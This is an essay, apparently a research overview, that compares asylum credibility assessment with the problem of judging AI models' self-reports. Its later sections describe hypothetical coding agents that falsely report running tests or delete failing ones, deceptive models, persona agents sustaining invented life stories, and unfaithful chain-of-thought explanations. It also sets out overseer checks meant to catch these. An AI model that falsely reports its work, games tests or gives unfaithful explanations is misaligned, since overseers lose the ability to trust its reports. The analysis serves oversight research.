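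Pairs of liars agreed with each other more than pairs of truthful people did, probably because the liars had planned what to say. This is a problem for asylum offices, which count agreement between relatives in an applicant's favour.

Evans Cameron considers the finding well established, but most of the papers she cites for it come from one research group. The volunteers lied because an experimenter told them to, and most studies of consistency cover much shorter periods than an asylum claim. Someone maintaining a false life story for two years, while answering unexpected questions, might do worse than the volunteers. The experiments give good reason to doubt that contradictions are strong evidence of lying, but they do not show that the likelihood ratio in real asylum cases is exactly 1.

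A related belief is that consistent witnesses are accurate. Odinot, Memon and colleagues (2013), in *Are Two Interviews Better Than One?*, showed 80 people a two-minute film of a man stalking a woman as she walked home. Trained interviewers questioned them twice within nine days. About a fifth of the details in the second interview were new, and 71% of those were correct. Of the details that people gave both times, 88% were correct. Repeated details were therefore more likely to be correct than details given only once. But witnesses who were more consistent overall were not clearly more accurate overall (the correlation was 0.16, which could easily be due to chance).

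Outright contradictions, such as describing a jacket as red and later as blue, were extremely rare in this experiment. Nearly all the changes were additions and omissions. The conditions were good, with short delays, no interpreters and interviewers who told people not to guess. A contradiction may therefore be stronger evidence of lying when the interviewing is good. Asylum interviews often involve long delays and interpreters, so honest errors are likely to be more common.

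Evans Cameron accepts that an adjudicator may sometimes reasonably disbelieve someone because of a contradiction. It helps to consider how easily an honest person could have made the mistake. Honest people often get dates, counts, durations, the order of events and the exact words of a conversation wrong. They are less likely to say that they have never been in prison and later describe six months in a cell. Even then, shame or a bad translation might be the reason, so the adjudicator should ask about the contradiction before drawing a conclusion.

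A contradiction can also matter when the speaker is honest. Suppose a claim depends on whether a woman left a political party before or after the government banned it, and she has given both dates. The adjudicator may be sure that she is sincere and still not know which date to accept. Evans Cameron complains that adjudicators seldom use contradictions in this way, and that they usually care only that the answer changed, not which answer is true.

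### Four reasons a model contradicts itself

A model's parameters, the numbers set in training, normally stay the same from one run to the next, and its earlier answers in a conversation are usually part of its input. So a model that contradicts itself has not forgotten anything in the human sense. Suppose a coding agent finishes a job and its overseer asks whether it ran the tests. If the agent says yes in one run and no in another, there are at least four possible reasons.

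The first is random sampling. A model writes its answer piece by piece, and developers usually have it choose each piece at random, with likelier pieces chosen more often. Suppose it answers yes to a question in 70% of runs and no in 30%. An overseer who asks the question in two separate runs then has a 42% chance (2 × 0.7 × 0.3) of seeing a contradiction, even if nothing has changed between them.

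An AI may also contradict itself without lying because its answers can depend on how a question is worded. It may answer "Did you run the tests?" and "You did run the tests, didn't you?" differently, and an irrelevant remark before a question may change its answer.

The model may also have no stable belief about whether the tests ran. If nothing in its input shows whether they did, it may give whichever answer sounds likely each time it is asked, like the woman who guessed how many phone calls she had received.

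Finally, the model may be deceiving the overseer. Its input shows that the tests never ran, but it reports that they did because that answer gets the job approved. A deceptive model might contradict itself by telling the truth when nothing depends on the answer, or it might give the same false answer every time.

An overseer can separate these causes to some extent. Repeating the identical question shows the effect of sampling, and rewording it shows the effect of wording. If the answer varies widely whatever the overseer does, the model probably has no settled answer. These tests don't detect deceit directly. To look for deceit, the overseer would need to vary whether the model could gain from a false answer, or check the answer against a log.

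### What rewording reveals

Wu, Jiang and Aragam (2026), in *Is This Your Final Answer?*, measured how much models' answers change when each question is preceded by an irrelevant sentence on the same topic. For example, they began an arithmetic problem about visitors to Buckingham Palace with a remark about tourists at an ancient castle. They collected 30 answers to the original question and 30 to the altered versions, then converted the difference between the two sets into a score from 0 to 1, which they call cross-contextual consistency. A high score means that the extra sentence made little difference.

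They then tested whether correct answers had higher scores than wrong ones, using 16 models and six sets of test questions. Each figure below is the chance, averaged over the models, that a randomly chosen correct answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than a coin toss. For comparison, the table includes two other measures, which are how well a model's answers agree when it gets the same question repeatedly and the model's stated confidence.

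| Test questions | Consistency across contexts | Agreement on repeated questions | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| School arithmetic | 0.917 | 0.861 | 0.532 |
| Long factual answers | 0.873 | 0.858 | 0.496 |
| Writing code | 0.847 | 0.812 | 0.528 |
| Short factual answers | 0.823 | 0.792 | 0.490 |
| Common sense | 0.722 | 0.643 | 0.542 |
| High-school statistics | 0.597 | 0.577 | 0.496 |

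Consistency is better evidence of accuracy here than it was among Odinot's witnesses, although the two studies are not strictly comparable. An overseer can learn something about whether a model's factual answer is right by asking again in a different context. How much they learn depends on the subject, since the score separates right from wrong answers well in arithmetic but hardly at all in high-school statistics. Wu and colleagues also note that a model can get stuck on one wrong answer and repeat it every time it is asked the same question. Changing the context makes this easier to catch, but a firm enough error would persist across contexts.

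These questions also had known answers, and nobody had asked the models to lie, so the scores measure how often an unstable answer is wrong, not how often it is dishonest.

Szeider (2026), in *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance*, studied statements closer to testimony. He asked four models to submit data to a system that rejected every attempt and gave a new reason each time. The models were GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4, which newer models have since overtaken. With every action, the model had to describe its current state in a few words and rate its discomfort from 1 (at ease) to 7 (maximum distress).

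In half of the main runs, the model could also use a tool described as clearing built-up strain and returning the system to a neutral state. The tool only returned a message that the reset was complete. In the other half, the model had a tool that reported that the system was working normally. Szeider set the models' randomness to its minimum, so sampling is unlikely to explain the results.

After a model used the "reset" tool, its discomfort rating fell by 1.17 points on average, although it was no closer to finishing, and none of the study's 200 runs succeeded. In one run, Opus went from "frustrated" and a rating of 5 to "cautiously optimistic" and a rating of 3. The neutral tool had much less effect. Opus's ratings did not fall after using it, and Gemini's fell by 0.30, compared with 1.52 after the reset tool. For GPT-5.1, whose ratings were low to begin with, the difference between the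 tools could have been due to chance.

Szeider then varied the wording to find out what caused the drop. The soothing description alone lowered the ratings, even when the tool returned a plainer message. He also told the models that such language was cosmetic and that they should report only on whether the task was succeeding, but Gemini's and Grok's ratings still fell. Opus stopped using the tool, and GPT-5.1 used it too rarely for a useful comparison.

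Most of the change between the two ratings came from a few sentences in a tool description, but an overseer who saw only the ratings might suspect that one of them was insincere. Szeider points out that the second rating could be accurate, if the description changed something inside the model the way a placebo can reduce a patient's pain. He cannot tell from his experiment whether this happened or the model simply wrote what fitted the description. Either way, the change is not evidence of deceit, and the ratings are a poor guide to how the task is going.

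### Consistent and false

The idea that liars eventually contradict themselves has also inspired a test for models. *PICON* (Kim, Im and colleagues, 2026) examined persona agents, which are models that play a particular person, for instance to replace a human participant in a study. Its method comes from a CIA report on how the Hungarian secret police exposed false identities. An automated interviewer asked ten basic questions about age, work and family, then forty follow-up questions that built on earlier answers, and finally the basic questions again. Sixty-three real people went through the same interrogation.

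Among the real people, 94% of answers did not contradict anything they had said before, compared with 97% or 98% for three groups of personas describing invented people. Contradictions were therefore two to three times as common among the real people. In a comparison between these groups, a contradiction would be evidence that the speaker was truthful, because its likelihood ratio would be below 1.

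Part of the personas' advantage came from dodging questions, which left them with fewer statements to contradict. They gave a proper answer to between 60% and 71% of the questions, compared with 86% for the real people. Other persona agents contradicted themselves far more, and in the worst group only 54% of answers were free of conflict. When Kim and colleagues combined all their measures of consistency, no group of agents matched the humans. Still, the three groups show that a model can keep up a false life story through fifty linked questions with fewer contradictions than most people make in telling a true one.

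One reason may be that a model in a conversation has the transcript of what it has already said. Granhag and Strömwall's liars also worked from their earlier statements, but the model has an exact copy. Kim and colleagues removed the transcript by asking each persona the basic questions in a fresh session. The share of answers that matched then ranged from 31% in one group to 92% in another. When they turned off random sampling and shuffled the order of the questions, the share ranged from 15% to 95%, so some personas still gave different answers. Overseers who want to test a story should therefore question the model in separate sessions, where it cannot copy its earlier answers.

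Even then, training can produce an answer that is the same in every session and still false. If Claude 3.5 Haiku claimed in a thousand fresh sessions to have added 36 and 59 by carrying the one, its explanation would be consistent and wrong every time. Asylum offices face a similar problem with applicants whose advisers have given them a ready-made story.

An overseer can rerun a model many times to measure precisely how often it gives each answer, which no asylum interview allows. If a model says yes in 70% of runs, an estimate from 30 runs will usually fall within about 16 percentage points of the true rate, and one from 1,000 runs within about three. Once the overseer knows the rate, they learn almost nothing more from a contradiction between any two answers. If the coding agent says in 970 of 1,000 runs that it ran the tests, the overseer knows what the agent tends to say, but still has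 to check the log to find out whether the tests ran.

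## Does a detailed account deserve more belief?

Laboratory evidence supports detail more strongly than consistency as a sign of truth. Someone who spent three weeks in a cell can describe the bucket, the guard's cough and the hour when the light went off, while someone who was never there has to invent such details and remember them later. The EU's asylum agency tells officials that people describe their own experiences in more detail than experiences that are not theirs, according to *What is the required level of detailedness in asylum narratives*, a master's thesis at the University of Turku (Heikola, 2026). But many truthful applicants say little, because of illness, upbringing or the way officials question them. Language models can produce as much detail as anyone wants, whether or not it is true.

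### The evidence for detail

People are bad at spotting lies. In *The use-the-best heuristic facilitates deception detection*, Verschuere, Lin and colleagues (2023) report that across studies of more than 24,000 people, judges were right about 54% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. The researchers suspected that this was partly because people weigh many nearly worthless cues, so they ran nine experiments to test the effect of using only the best one.

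In two of the experiments, volunteers read students' accounts of their last fifteen minutes on campus. Half the accounts were lies by students who had just carried out a mock theft of an exam. Volunteers who could use any cue they liked were right 50% to 52% of the time. The figure was 65% to 67% for volunteers who only rated how detailed each account was.

In another experiment, four interviewers questioned 44 people, scored their detail from 0 to 10 on the spot and believed anyone who got 6 or more. They correctly classified 91% of the truthful people and 67% of the liars. That means about 14 of the 21 liars scored below 6, compared with only 2 of the 23 truthful people, so liars were nearly 8 times as likely to score low. At that likelihood ratio, a low score would raise an adjudicator's estimate of the chance that someone was lying from 40% to 84%. But the ratio depends heavily on the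 two truthful people who scored low. If there had been four, it would have been about half as large.

Adding cues made people's judgments less accurate. In the last two experiments, people who judged by detail alone were right 59% and 66% of the time. Those who also considered emotion, unexpected complications and admitted gaps in memory were right 54% and 59% of the time. This is a problem for asylum offices, which ask officials to weigh several indicators together.

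Kleinberg, Loconte and Verschuere (2025) later found a weaker effect in *Effective faking of verbal deception detection with target-aligned adversarial attacks*, using 505 written stories, some about real events in the writer's life and some invented. A randomly chosen true story got a higher detail rating than a randomly chosen false one 58% of the time, compared with 71% and 72% for the campus accounts. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest that stories about people's lives may be harder to judge. Asylum claims are such stories, so the lower figure may be the better guide.

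Verschuere and colleagues acknowledge other limits. As in the experiments on consistency, the liars were following instructions. Little was at stake, and the truth tellers were willing and able to give details, whereas some asylum applicants can hardly bear to talk about what happened. Applicants who lie have had months to prepare, and they don't need to invent everything. A man imprisoned for theft can describe his cell accurately and lie only about why he was in it.

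### Truthful people who say little

Some people with depression or PTSD have what psychologists call overgeneral memory. They tend to recall categories of events instead of a specific event. For example, when asked about a time she was afraid, a woman might say "when the soldiers used to come" and find it hard to describe any one night.

Most of the early evidence came from Western patients, but Belinda Graham, Jane Herlihy and Chris Brewin tested 38 refugees and asylum seekers from 18 countries. They asked each person for a memory in response to each of 16 emotional words. People with PTSD and depression recalled a smaller share of specific memories, and those with PTSD more often recalled nothing. CSEL's *Digested* (2014), a summary from the researchers' own centre, says the result supports the idea that officials who expect rich detail are less likely to believe people with PTSD. It adds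 that the study could not separate the effects of PTSD from those of depression.

In *A Systematic Review of Autobiographical Memory and Mental Health Research on Refugees*, Khan, Kuhn and Haque (2021) examined 22 studies and found that refugees' memories were often unspecific and that many refugees failed to retrieve a memory when asked. One explanation is that people search memory from the general to the particular, starting with a period such as "the war" and narrowing to a single day. Distress can interrupt the search, or a person may stop early because going further hurts.

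However, Khan and colleagues also mention a study in which refugees with PTSD told researchers more about their traumatic experiences, even after three years, than traumatised refugees without PTSD did. A test with single words is also quite unlike an asylum interview, in which the official asks about a particular event, such as an arrest. The test shows that some traumatised people have trouble recalling specific memories, but it does not show how much they would say about the events behind their claim.

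Culture also affects the detail people give. *Culture and credibility*, a research review by de Bruïne, Vredeveldt and van Koppen (2023), reports that people from individualistic societies tend to give longer and more specific accounts centred on themselves, while people from collectivistic societies talk more about groups and routines. Someone from a collectivistic society who describes a raid on a village may say a lot about how everyone fled and almost nothing about what the attackers looked like.

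Some details that officials want were never in the person's memory. Witnesses from rural areas in international criminal trials often could not say when they were born or how long they had been married, because they did not keep track of calendar dates. A Rwandan witness could place a political rally only "sometime during the rainy season". Some asylum applicants know the answer but don't give it. A Somali man who could identify the tallest building in Mogadishu said no when officials asked if he knew it, because he had never been inside and did not feel he could say yes.

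The interview itself can also limit how much detail people give. They give less through an interpreter than when they speak directly to the interviewer. About four-fifths of the questions in the Dutch and Finnish interviews that researchers have analysed were closed ones, such as "Who threatened you?", which invite short answers. Heikola cites a 2025 study in which almost half of the asylum seekers said that interviewers had interrupted them and that they felt they had to be brief.

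Detail can still be useful across cultures. One experiment compared British, Israeli-Arab and Chinese speakers and found that truth tellers gave more detail than liars in every group. But the British speakers gave more detail overall than the others, which can mislead an official who applies one standard to everybody. To use invented figures, suppose truthful people in one group give 40 details on average and liars 30, while in another group truthful people give 28 and liars 20. An official who expects at least 29 will believe the typical liar from the first group and disbelieve the typical truthful person from the second.

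An official who knew the usual level of detail for each group could correct for this, but little of the necessary research exists. Most cross-cultural studies compare Westerners with East Asians, whereas the largest groups of applicants in the EU in 2021 came from Syria, Afghanistan and Iraq. In at least one study, North Africans gave more details of time and place when they lied than when they told the truth, which reverses the usual cue.

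### How much is enough?

No asylum office has set how many details are sufficient. Heikola tried to find the number that Finnish officials use in practice by counting the details in 30 cases from 2017 and 2018. She divided each case into topics, such as a kidnapping or a threatening call, for a total of 135 topics. She counted "I went to my mother's house" as one detail and "I went to my mother's house with my sister" as two. She then compared her counts with what the officials had written.

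| Official's view of the detail | Topics | Average details | Median | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sufficient | 9 | 88 | 55 | 32–189 |
| Insufficient | 41 | 58 | 50 | 8–226 |
| Not mentioned | 85 | 69 | 37 | 3–572 |

Officials judged one topic sufficiently detailed with 32 details and another insufficiently detailed with 226. In a statistical model that also took account of the questioning, the number of questions predicted the official's verdict, but the number of details did not. Each extra question raised the odds of "sufficient" over "insufficient" by about 10%. A higher proportion of open questions also raised those odds, although the estimate of how much was extremely imprecise. The officials believed the accounts of all nine topics that they found sufficiently detailed, and none of the 41 that they found insufficiently detailed.

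Heikola concludes that officials judged detail subjectively and no better than chance. Her data are too thin to support the claim about chance. The "sufficient" group had only nine topics, a limitation she warns about herself, so the study could easily have missed a real effect, and the average in that group was higher. Counting details also treats them all alike, while an official may reasonably care more about a guard's nickname than about the colour of a door.

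The finding about questions is still worrying, because the official decides how many to ask. An official who loses interest in a topic after four questions may get an answer with little detail and then hold that against the applicant. Heikola suggests that an applicant's account of a topic may also seem detailed simply because the official spent a long time on it.

### Counting only what can be checked

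The verifiability approach counts only the details that an investigator could check. Its inventors reasoned that a liar faces a dilemma, because a vague story sounds false but any added fact could expose the lie. The liar can avoid this by giving details that nobody can check. For example, a liar might say "I sat by the window feeling sick" but not "I paid by card at the station café", because bank records could disprove it.

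Under this method, a detail is checkable if it describes something the speaker did with an identifiable person, something such a person saw, or something a document, camera or device may have recorded. In *Exploiting Liars' Verbal Strategies by Examining the Verifiability of Details*, Nahari, Vrij and Fisher (2014) had 38 people write a true or false account of a recent half hour. Liars gave as many uncheckable details as truth tellers but fewer checkable ones. Counting the checkable details, without checking any of them, classified 79% of the writers correctly, compared with 63% when all details were counted.

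In a second experiment, the same team told some of the writers in advance that an investigator would look for checkable details. This encouraged truth tellers to add more of them, and they averaged about 18, against 7 for liars. Verschuere, Schutte and colleagues (2021), in *The verifiability approach to deception detection*, repeated that part of the experiment with 72 people in the Netherlands. Truth tellers again gave more checkable details, but the standardised difference fell from 1.14 to 0.49. If the counts follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen truth teller would give more checkable details than a randomly chosen liar 79% of the time with the first figure and 64% with the second. In the replication, counting every detail, checkable or not, distinguished truth tellers from liars better (0.80, or 71%).

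An independent test was overdue, because each of the 13 earlier reports in a recent review had at least one of the method's three inventors as a co-author. A meta-analysis, *Discriminating deceptive from truthful statements using the verifiability approach* (2021), also found an average difference of 0.49. The difference was larger when the statement was a suspect's alibi and smaller when speakers had an incentive to appear credible, and asylum applicants have a very strong one.

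The method also depends on the liar's fear that somebody will check. An investigator on a Dutch campus can ask at the canteen. A Home Office caseworker can't ring a police station abroad to find out whether officers there tortured a particular man, and trying might endanger his family. A dishonest applicant who understands this can name the station and the sergeant at little risk, while an honest one may leave out a friend's name to protect the friend.

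### Detail costs a model almost nothing

A human liar has to work to produce detail and runs a risk by giving it. A language model can write "at 14:02" about as easily as "this afternoon". Kleinberg and colleagues also had a language model rewrite false stories for readers who judge by detail, and those readers could then no longer tell true from false. People had invented the original stories, but the result shows how easily a model can produce the kind of detail that people find convincing.

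A model can also give a specific answer when it doesn't know the right one, and the more often it guesses, the less reliable its answers are. Imagine two models that each know the answers to 60 questions out of 100 and can decline to answer the rest. One guesses on 20 of the other 40 and gets them all wrong, so 75% of the answers it gives are right. The other guesses on only two and gets both wrong, so about 97% of its answers are right. An overseer who sees a confident date in each model's output can't tell from the date which model guesses more.

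How often a model guesses on questions about the world would not show how often it makes up details about its own work. An agent's report on a job is in one way easier to get right than an answer about the world, because the facts are often in its input. The report is also easier to check.

### "All 214 tests passed at 14:02"

Suppose a coding agent ends a job by reporting that 214 tests passed and giving the time. The report sounds copied from a screen, and an overseer may find it more convincing than "the tests pass". But an agent that never ran the tests could write it just as easily. It might have seen the number in the project's documentation or in the output of an earlier run, and it may have access to a clock.

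The sentence makes four claims that the overseer can check separately.

| Claim | Where to look | What a match establishes |
|---|---|---|
| The agent ran the tests | Log of commands | A test run took place |
| There were 214 | Output of the test program | The size of the run |
| All of them passed | Results in the same output | No test failed or was skipped |
| It happened at 14:02 | Timestamp in the log | Which version of the code the run covered |

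Of 100 hypothetical reports like this one, 80 are true. In 12 of the false ones the agent never ran the tests, and in the other 8 it ran them but some failed. If the agent always gives a number and a time, the detail has a likelihood ratio of 1, so an overseer who has read only the report should still put the chance that it is true at 80%. If the log then shows a run of 214 tests at 14:02, that rules out the 12 cases without a run. The remaining reports are 80 true and 8 false, so the chance rises to 91%. The overseer still has to read the results to find out whether all the tests passed, because the number and time would also match in the 8 false cases.

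Unchecked detail deserves some weight if an overseer has already checked many of this agent's reports and found that it gives exact times more often when it really ran the tests. That weight applies only to this agent on that kind of job. Without such evidence, the overseer has no reason to give unchecked detail any weight.

A report that passes all four checks can still be misleading. If the agent edited the code at 14:10, the tests covered an older version. The agent may also have deleted a failing test or rewritten it so it could not fail, which the project's version history would show. And 214 good results do not prove the software works, because the tests may miss the broken part.

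Asking agents for detail still makes sense, because an overseer can use a number and a time to find the right line of the log, while "the tests pass" gives them little to look up. The log must come from a system that the agent cannot edit. Otherwise the overseer is comparing one of the agent's statements with another.

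## Does an implausible account show deceit, or only the judge's unfamiliarity?

An account is implausible when its events seem unlikely to the person judging it. UNHCR recommends that officials consider the "realistic likelihood of events", and a story is commonly considered implausible only if it falls outside human experience of what can happen. Skrifvars and colleagues point out that this definition is precise but does not settle whose experience counts. A Finnish official may have to estimate what a militia commander would do in a country the official has never visited.

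In laboratory studies, plausibility helps a little in telling true statements from false ones. A 2003 review of research on lying by DePaulo and colleagues ranked it eighth among 50 cues, with a standardised difference of 0.23 between true and false statements. If the ratings follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen true statement would seem more plausible than a randomly chosen false one about 56% of the time. Speakers and judges in such experiments usually come from the same society, so plausibility may well be less useful in an asylum office.

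### The judge's own experience

A British commission on asylum recommended that judges use "common sense and experience". Herlihy and colleagues cite the legal scholar Graycar, who concluded that much of this experience is personal. She argued that, at worst, judges ask what they or people they know would have done.

One British judge disbelieved a woman's account of how she had paid for her journey, partly because her husband had sent her abroad before anyone in his own family, including his sister, who had been raped. The judge also thought it odd that the woman's mother had followed a month later, leaving six daughters aged 9 to 15 with neighbours. These objections assume that a family first sends whoever has suffered most, and that a mother does not leave her children. But the family may have thought the wife was in more danger than the sister, and the mother was apparently more at risk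 than her daughters. Dutch officials seem to have made a similar assumption about mothers. Spijkerboer reviewed 252 files of single women seeking asylum in the Netherlands and found that officials did not readily believe women who had fled without their children.

One Finnish official doubted a law firm's letter because it contained typing errors, presumably judging it by the standards of Finnish law firms. Another thought it implausible that a renowned lawyer would have only one, inexperienced, employee. A third reasoned that an applicant with a history of substance abuse could be expected to avoid alcohol if it caused serious problems, but many people, including in Finland, keep drinking despite such problems. Officials also disagreed about how long a threat lasts, estimating anything from a few months to several years. They seldom explained their reasoning or considered other explanations.

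### How frightened people behave

The largest body of evidence on this kind of reasoning comes from Canada. In *Risk and the Reasonable Refugee*, Evans Cameron (2023) analysed the 303 refusals mentioned earlier, which 25 adjudicators in Montreal wrote in the first five months of 2016. In 259 of them the adjudicator found that the applicant had lied, and 162 of those findings (63%) relied partly on how the applicant had responded to danger. In the random sample from 2019 the figure was 38%, so the Montreal figure may be high for Canada as a whole.

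| Adjudicator's objection | Decisions (of 259) | An explanation that one or more applicants gave |
|---|---|---|
| Claimed asylum in Canada or elsewhere too late | 75 (29%) | Still had a valid visa and was in no danger of removal |
| Took some other risk | 62 (24%) | While hiding from her father, went only to cafés and beaches he did not normally visit |
| Left home too late | 45 (17%) | Was attached to her roots, her culture and her parents |
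| Did not claim in another country on the way | 38 (15%) | Knew that many people, including other Syrians, had failed to get asylum in the United States |
| Went back home | 36 (14%) | A relative was ill or dying |

(Some decisions contain more than one objection.)

In 70 of the 162 decisions, the adjudicator compared the applicant with an unspecified "person at risk". One, deciding a woman's claim, wrote that "a person who fears for his life" would claim protection at the first opportunity. In 38 decisions, the adjudicator expected the applicant to have acted immediately. No adjudicator drew on research about how people behave. One applicant's lawyer submitted an article by Evans Cameron on the subject, but the adjudicator gave it no weight, partly because it cited psychology instead of law.

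The research shows that people often stay in dangerous places. In an Israeli survey taken during a period of terrorist attacks, over 60% of participants felt their lives were in danger. None had fled their homes, and nearly half said they coped by trying to ignore the situation. More than a thousand studies have found that people are unrealistically optimistic about their own futures. One of the Montreal applicants had thought such things "could happen to someone else, but never to us".

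People also tend to fear a danger less once they have lived with it unharmed. One Montreal adjudicator assumed the opposite, reasoning that after nine years in Britain without legal status, under threat of deportation, an applicant would have hurried to claim asylum on reaching the United States. But the applicant may have learned from nine years without being caught that the risk was small. Another adjudicator was "stunned" that a man had left his hiding place to protect what remained of his property. Researchers who study floods, fires and hurricanes have repeatedly found people taking risks to protect their property.

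Evans Cameron also found that adjudicators shifted from asking what a frightened person *would* do to asking what one *should* do. An applicant can behave foolishly and still tell the truth. Some of the behaviour was also reasonable. One woman delayed her asylum claim because her main aim was to marry a Canadian. Citizens of her country won 37.5% of their refugee claims, while about 90% of applications to stay as a spouse or partner succeeded.

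Delay may still be some evidence of lying, despite this research. Much of the research concerns people facing natural disasters or attacks that could hit anybody, whereas many asylum applicants say that someone was looking for them personally. It shows that people in real danger often wait, but not that they wait as often as people who have invented the danger and so have no reason to hurry. If, hypothetically, 60% of truthful applicants and 90% of untruthful ones delayed, the likelihood ratio would be 1.5, and delay would be a weak sign of lying. Adjudicators who assume that a frightened person never waits will treat it as a much stronger sign.

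### Could the persecutor have done it better?

Judges and officials also have expectations about how persecutors behave. One British judge thought that if the authorities had wanted information about a man, they could have made discreet enquiries instead of arresting him. Another did not believe that a public prosecutor who had never met an applicant would swear at him, at his mother and at Kurds in general. Finnish officials doubted that armed groups would recruit people who were very young or had no military skills.

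Sweeney (2007), a legal scholar whom Skrifvars and colleagues cite, objects that comparing a persecutor with a reasonable person amounts to asking whether the persecution could have been more effective. An arrest may be a good way to frighten the neighbours even if it is a poor way to gather information. Police officers and militiamen can also be careless, badly informed or drunk.

Another reason to expect inefficient persecutors in true accounts is that applicants are people who got away. Those whom the police kept in custody or a militia killed never reach an asylum interview, so lucky escapes will be more common among truthful applicants than among everyone who was in danger. When an applicant claims to have escaped from a particular prison, the adjudicator therefore needs to know how people who did escape managed it, rather than how likely a prisoner was to escape.

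### What the applicant leaves unsaid

Sometimes an account seems strange because the official never heard part of the explanation. Research on intercultural communication distinguishes cultures where people state things explicitly from those where they expect the listener to infer more from context. People also differ in how far they defer to authority. Skrifvars and colleagues note that some applicants find it inappropriate, or even shameful, to correct an official or add to what the official has said.

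Suppose an official sums up a man's story by saying that the police released him for lack of evidence. In fact his uncle bribed them, but the man thinks it would be rude to correct the official. The record now describes police who arrest a man twice and let him go for no good reason, which a judge may later find implausible. An instruction to "tell everything" can also mislead an applicant, who may take it to mean everything about the arrest and leave out the quarrel over land that led a neighbour to inform on him.

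Rousseau and colleagues examined forty Canadian refusals that lawyers, doctors or psychologists had disagreed with, and found many cross-cultural misunderstandings. Because they chose disputed cases, the study does not show how common such misunderstandings are. Research on cross-cultural communication describes differences between large groups, so it does not tell an official how a particular applicant communicates. But the official can still ask why the police let the man go.

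An official who has already made up their mind may not ask further questions. People tend to give too much weight to first impressions and to hold on to them when new evidence points the other way. According to Skrifvars and colleagues, *Dropping the Anchor* (Maegherman, van Veldhuizen and Horselenberg, 2018), a study of how officials use plausibility, found this tendency in asylum decisions too. An official can judge whether a story is likely after hearing only its outline, long before there are two statements to compare. One official quoted in the legal literature claimed to know within a minute whether somebody was lying. If an official's first view affects which later answers seem vague or contradictory, a refusal that lists implausibility, vagueness and contradiction as separate faults may rest mostly on that first view.

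### When an implausibility finding is sound

Adjudicators need some test of plausibility. Some accounts are impossible, such as a man's claim that he spent last winter in a prison that had closed two years earlier. Others conflict with so much outside evidence that believing them would be unreasonable. Courts in Britain and Canada have tried to distinguish such cases from those in which the judge merely finds the story odd.

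The Court of Appeal's *HK v SSHD* (2006) concerned a young man from Sierra Leone. He said that members of another ethnic group had taken him into the bush, cut his chest, exposed him to biting ants and told him he was joining their secret society, the Wunde. He said one man then loosened his ropes because the others meant to kill him. The immigration tribunal gave eight reasons for disbelieving him, including that his captors would not have let him escape so easily.

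But the tribunal had a report from Professor Melissa Leach, who had done two years of fieldwork in Sierra Leone. She confirmed that the society existed and that people in the area had long used biting ants for torture and punishment, and she called the man's story plausible. Two doctors found scars that fitted his story. Lord Justice Neuberger wrote that inherent probability can be "a dangerous, even a wholly inappropriate, factor" in some asylum cases, because judges may know nothing of the society concerned. The court allowed the appeal because most of the tribunal's reasons were unsound. For example, the tribunal had no evidence about surnames when it rejected his statement that his surname was unusual. The court did not hold that the tribunal had to believe him.

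Another judge in the case, Lord Justice Chadwick, warned that if judges may not rely on their own sense of what is likely, people may conclude that wilder stories are harder to reject. Neuberger accepted that the point had force, but answered that this applicant had been consistent throughout and that expert evidence supported his account.

In Canada, the Federal Court held in *Valtchev* (2001) that adjudicators should find an account implausible only "in the clearest of cases". In *Ali Al Dya v Minister of Citizenship and Immigration* (2020), the same court explained that the events must be clearly unlikely, but need not be impossible. A tribunal may not reject evidence just because it describes something unusual.

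Al Dya said that Hezbollah had tried for two years to force him to fight in Syria. In 2015, he said, masked men with machine guns broke into his mother's house in Lebanon and seized him, but left without him when his mother and sister intervened. The refugee board's appeal division found the whole account implausible. It had statements from four professors, three Western embassies, two refugee councils and several other organisations that Hezbollah did not recruit by force. The contrary evidence came from a professor who mentioned anecdotal evidence of forced recruitment, mainly in rural areas, and a newspaper article about commanders' sons. The court upheld the refusal.

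The appeal division's doubt that armed men would give up so easily is the kind of reasoning that Sweeney criticises, and it would have been weak on its own. The reports on recruitment gave it a basis other than the adjudicator's imagination, but they describe what Hezbollah generally did, so they cannot rule out an exception. Country information can also make an odd claim easier to believe, as Leach's report did, but only if somebody has studied the matter, and hardly anyone outside the Wunde knew what happened at its initiations.

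### Familiar and false

An overseer who judges a model's explanation by its plausibility can make the same mistake as these adjudicators and disbelieve a strange account that is true. Researchers have paid more attention to the opposite risk, believing a familiar account that is false. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) is the usual reference for the distinction between plausible and faithful explanations, although the terms are older. A plausible explanation convinces people, while a faithful one accurately reflects how the model reached its output. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a judge who uses a model to predict whether an offender will commit another crime. They argue that the worst case may be one in which the judge believes a plausible but unfaithful explanation, because someone's sentence could depend on it.

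Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that researchers should not ask people to rate how faithful a model's explanations are. Anyone who understood the model well enough to do so would not need the explanation, so human ratings can only measure plausibility.

Even if people make better decisions with the explanations than without them, that doesn't prove much about whether the explanations are true. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights the words that supposedly led to its answer. It highlights random meaningful words when the answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the answers with sensible-looking highlights, and would make better decisions as a result, yet every highlight would be false as an account of how the system worked. The plausibility of an explanation can therefore help an overseer judge whether an answer is correct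 without revealing anything about why the model gave it.

Models do produce convincing explanations of this kind. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a trigonometry problem to which researchers had added the hint that the answer was 4. The model wrote what looked like an ordinary worked solution, including a step that gave the value 0.8, and arrived at 4. When the researchers examined the network, they found that it had worked backwards from the hint to get 0.8, a value that would lead to 4.

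Recent experiments suggest that people are poor at noticing such things. *State over Tokens* (2025) cites a study by Levy and colleagues in which readers of a model's reasoning text failed to identify which parts had influenced others. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) cites two studies, by Palta and colleagues and by Fan and colleagues, in which people often found a model's explanation persuasive even though its answer was wrong. Those two studies are less direct evidence, because an explanation of a wrong answer can be faithful. For example, if a model's answer is wrong because it misread a date, an explanation that includes the misread date is accurate about the mistake.

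Making explanations more faithful may not make them look any different. *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say* (2025) trained models so that their explanations depended more on the same parts of the question as their answers did. Three graduate students then rated the explanations for plausibility from 1 to 3, giving the original models an average of 2.92 and the retrained ones 2.88. The ratings were meant only to check that training had not spoiled the writing, and three raters are very few. Still, the original models scored so close to the maximum that the ratings could hardly have shown an improvement. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis, also concludes that plausibility as people rate it and faithfulness as researchers currently measure it need not improve together.

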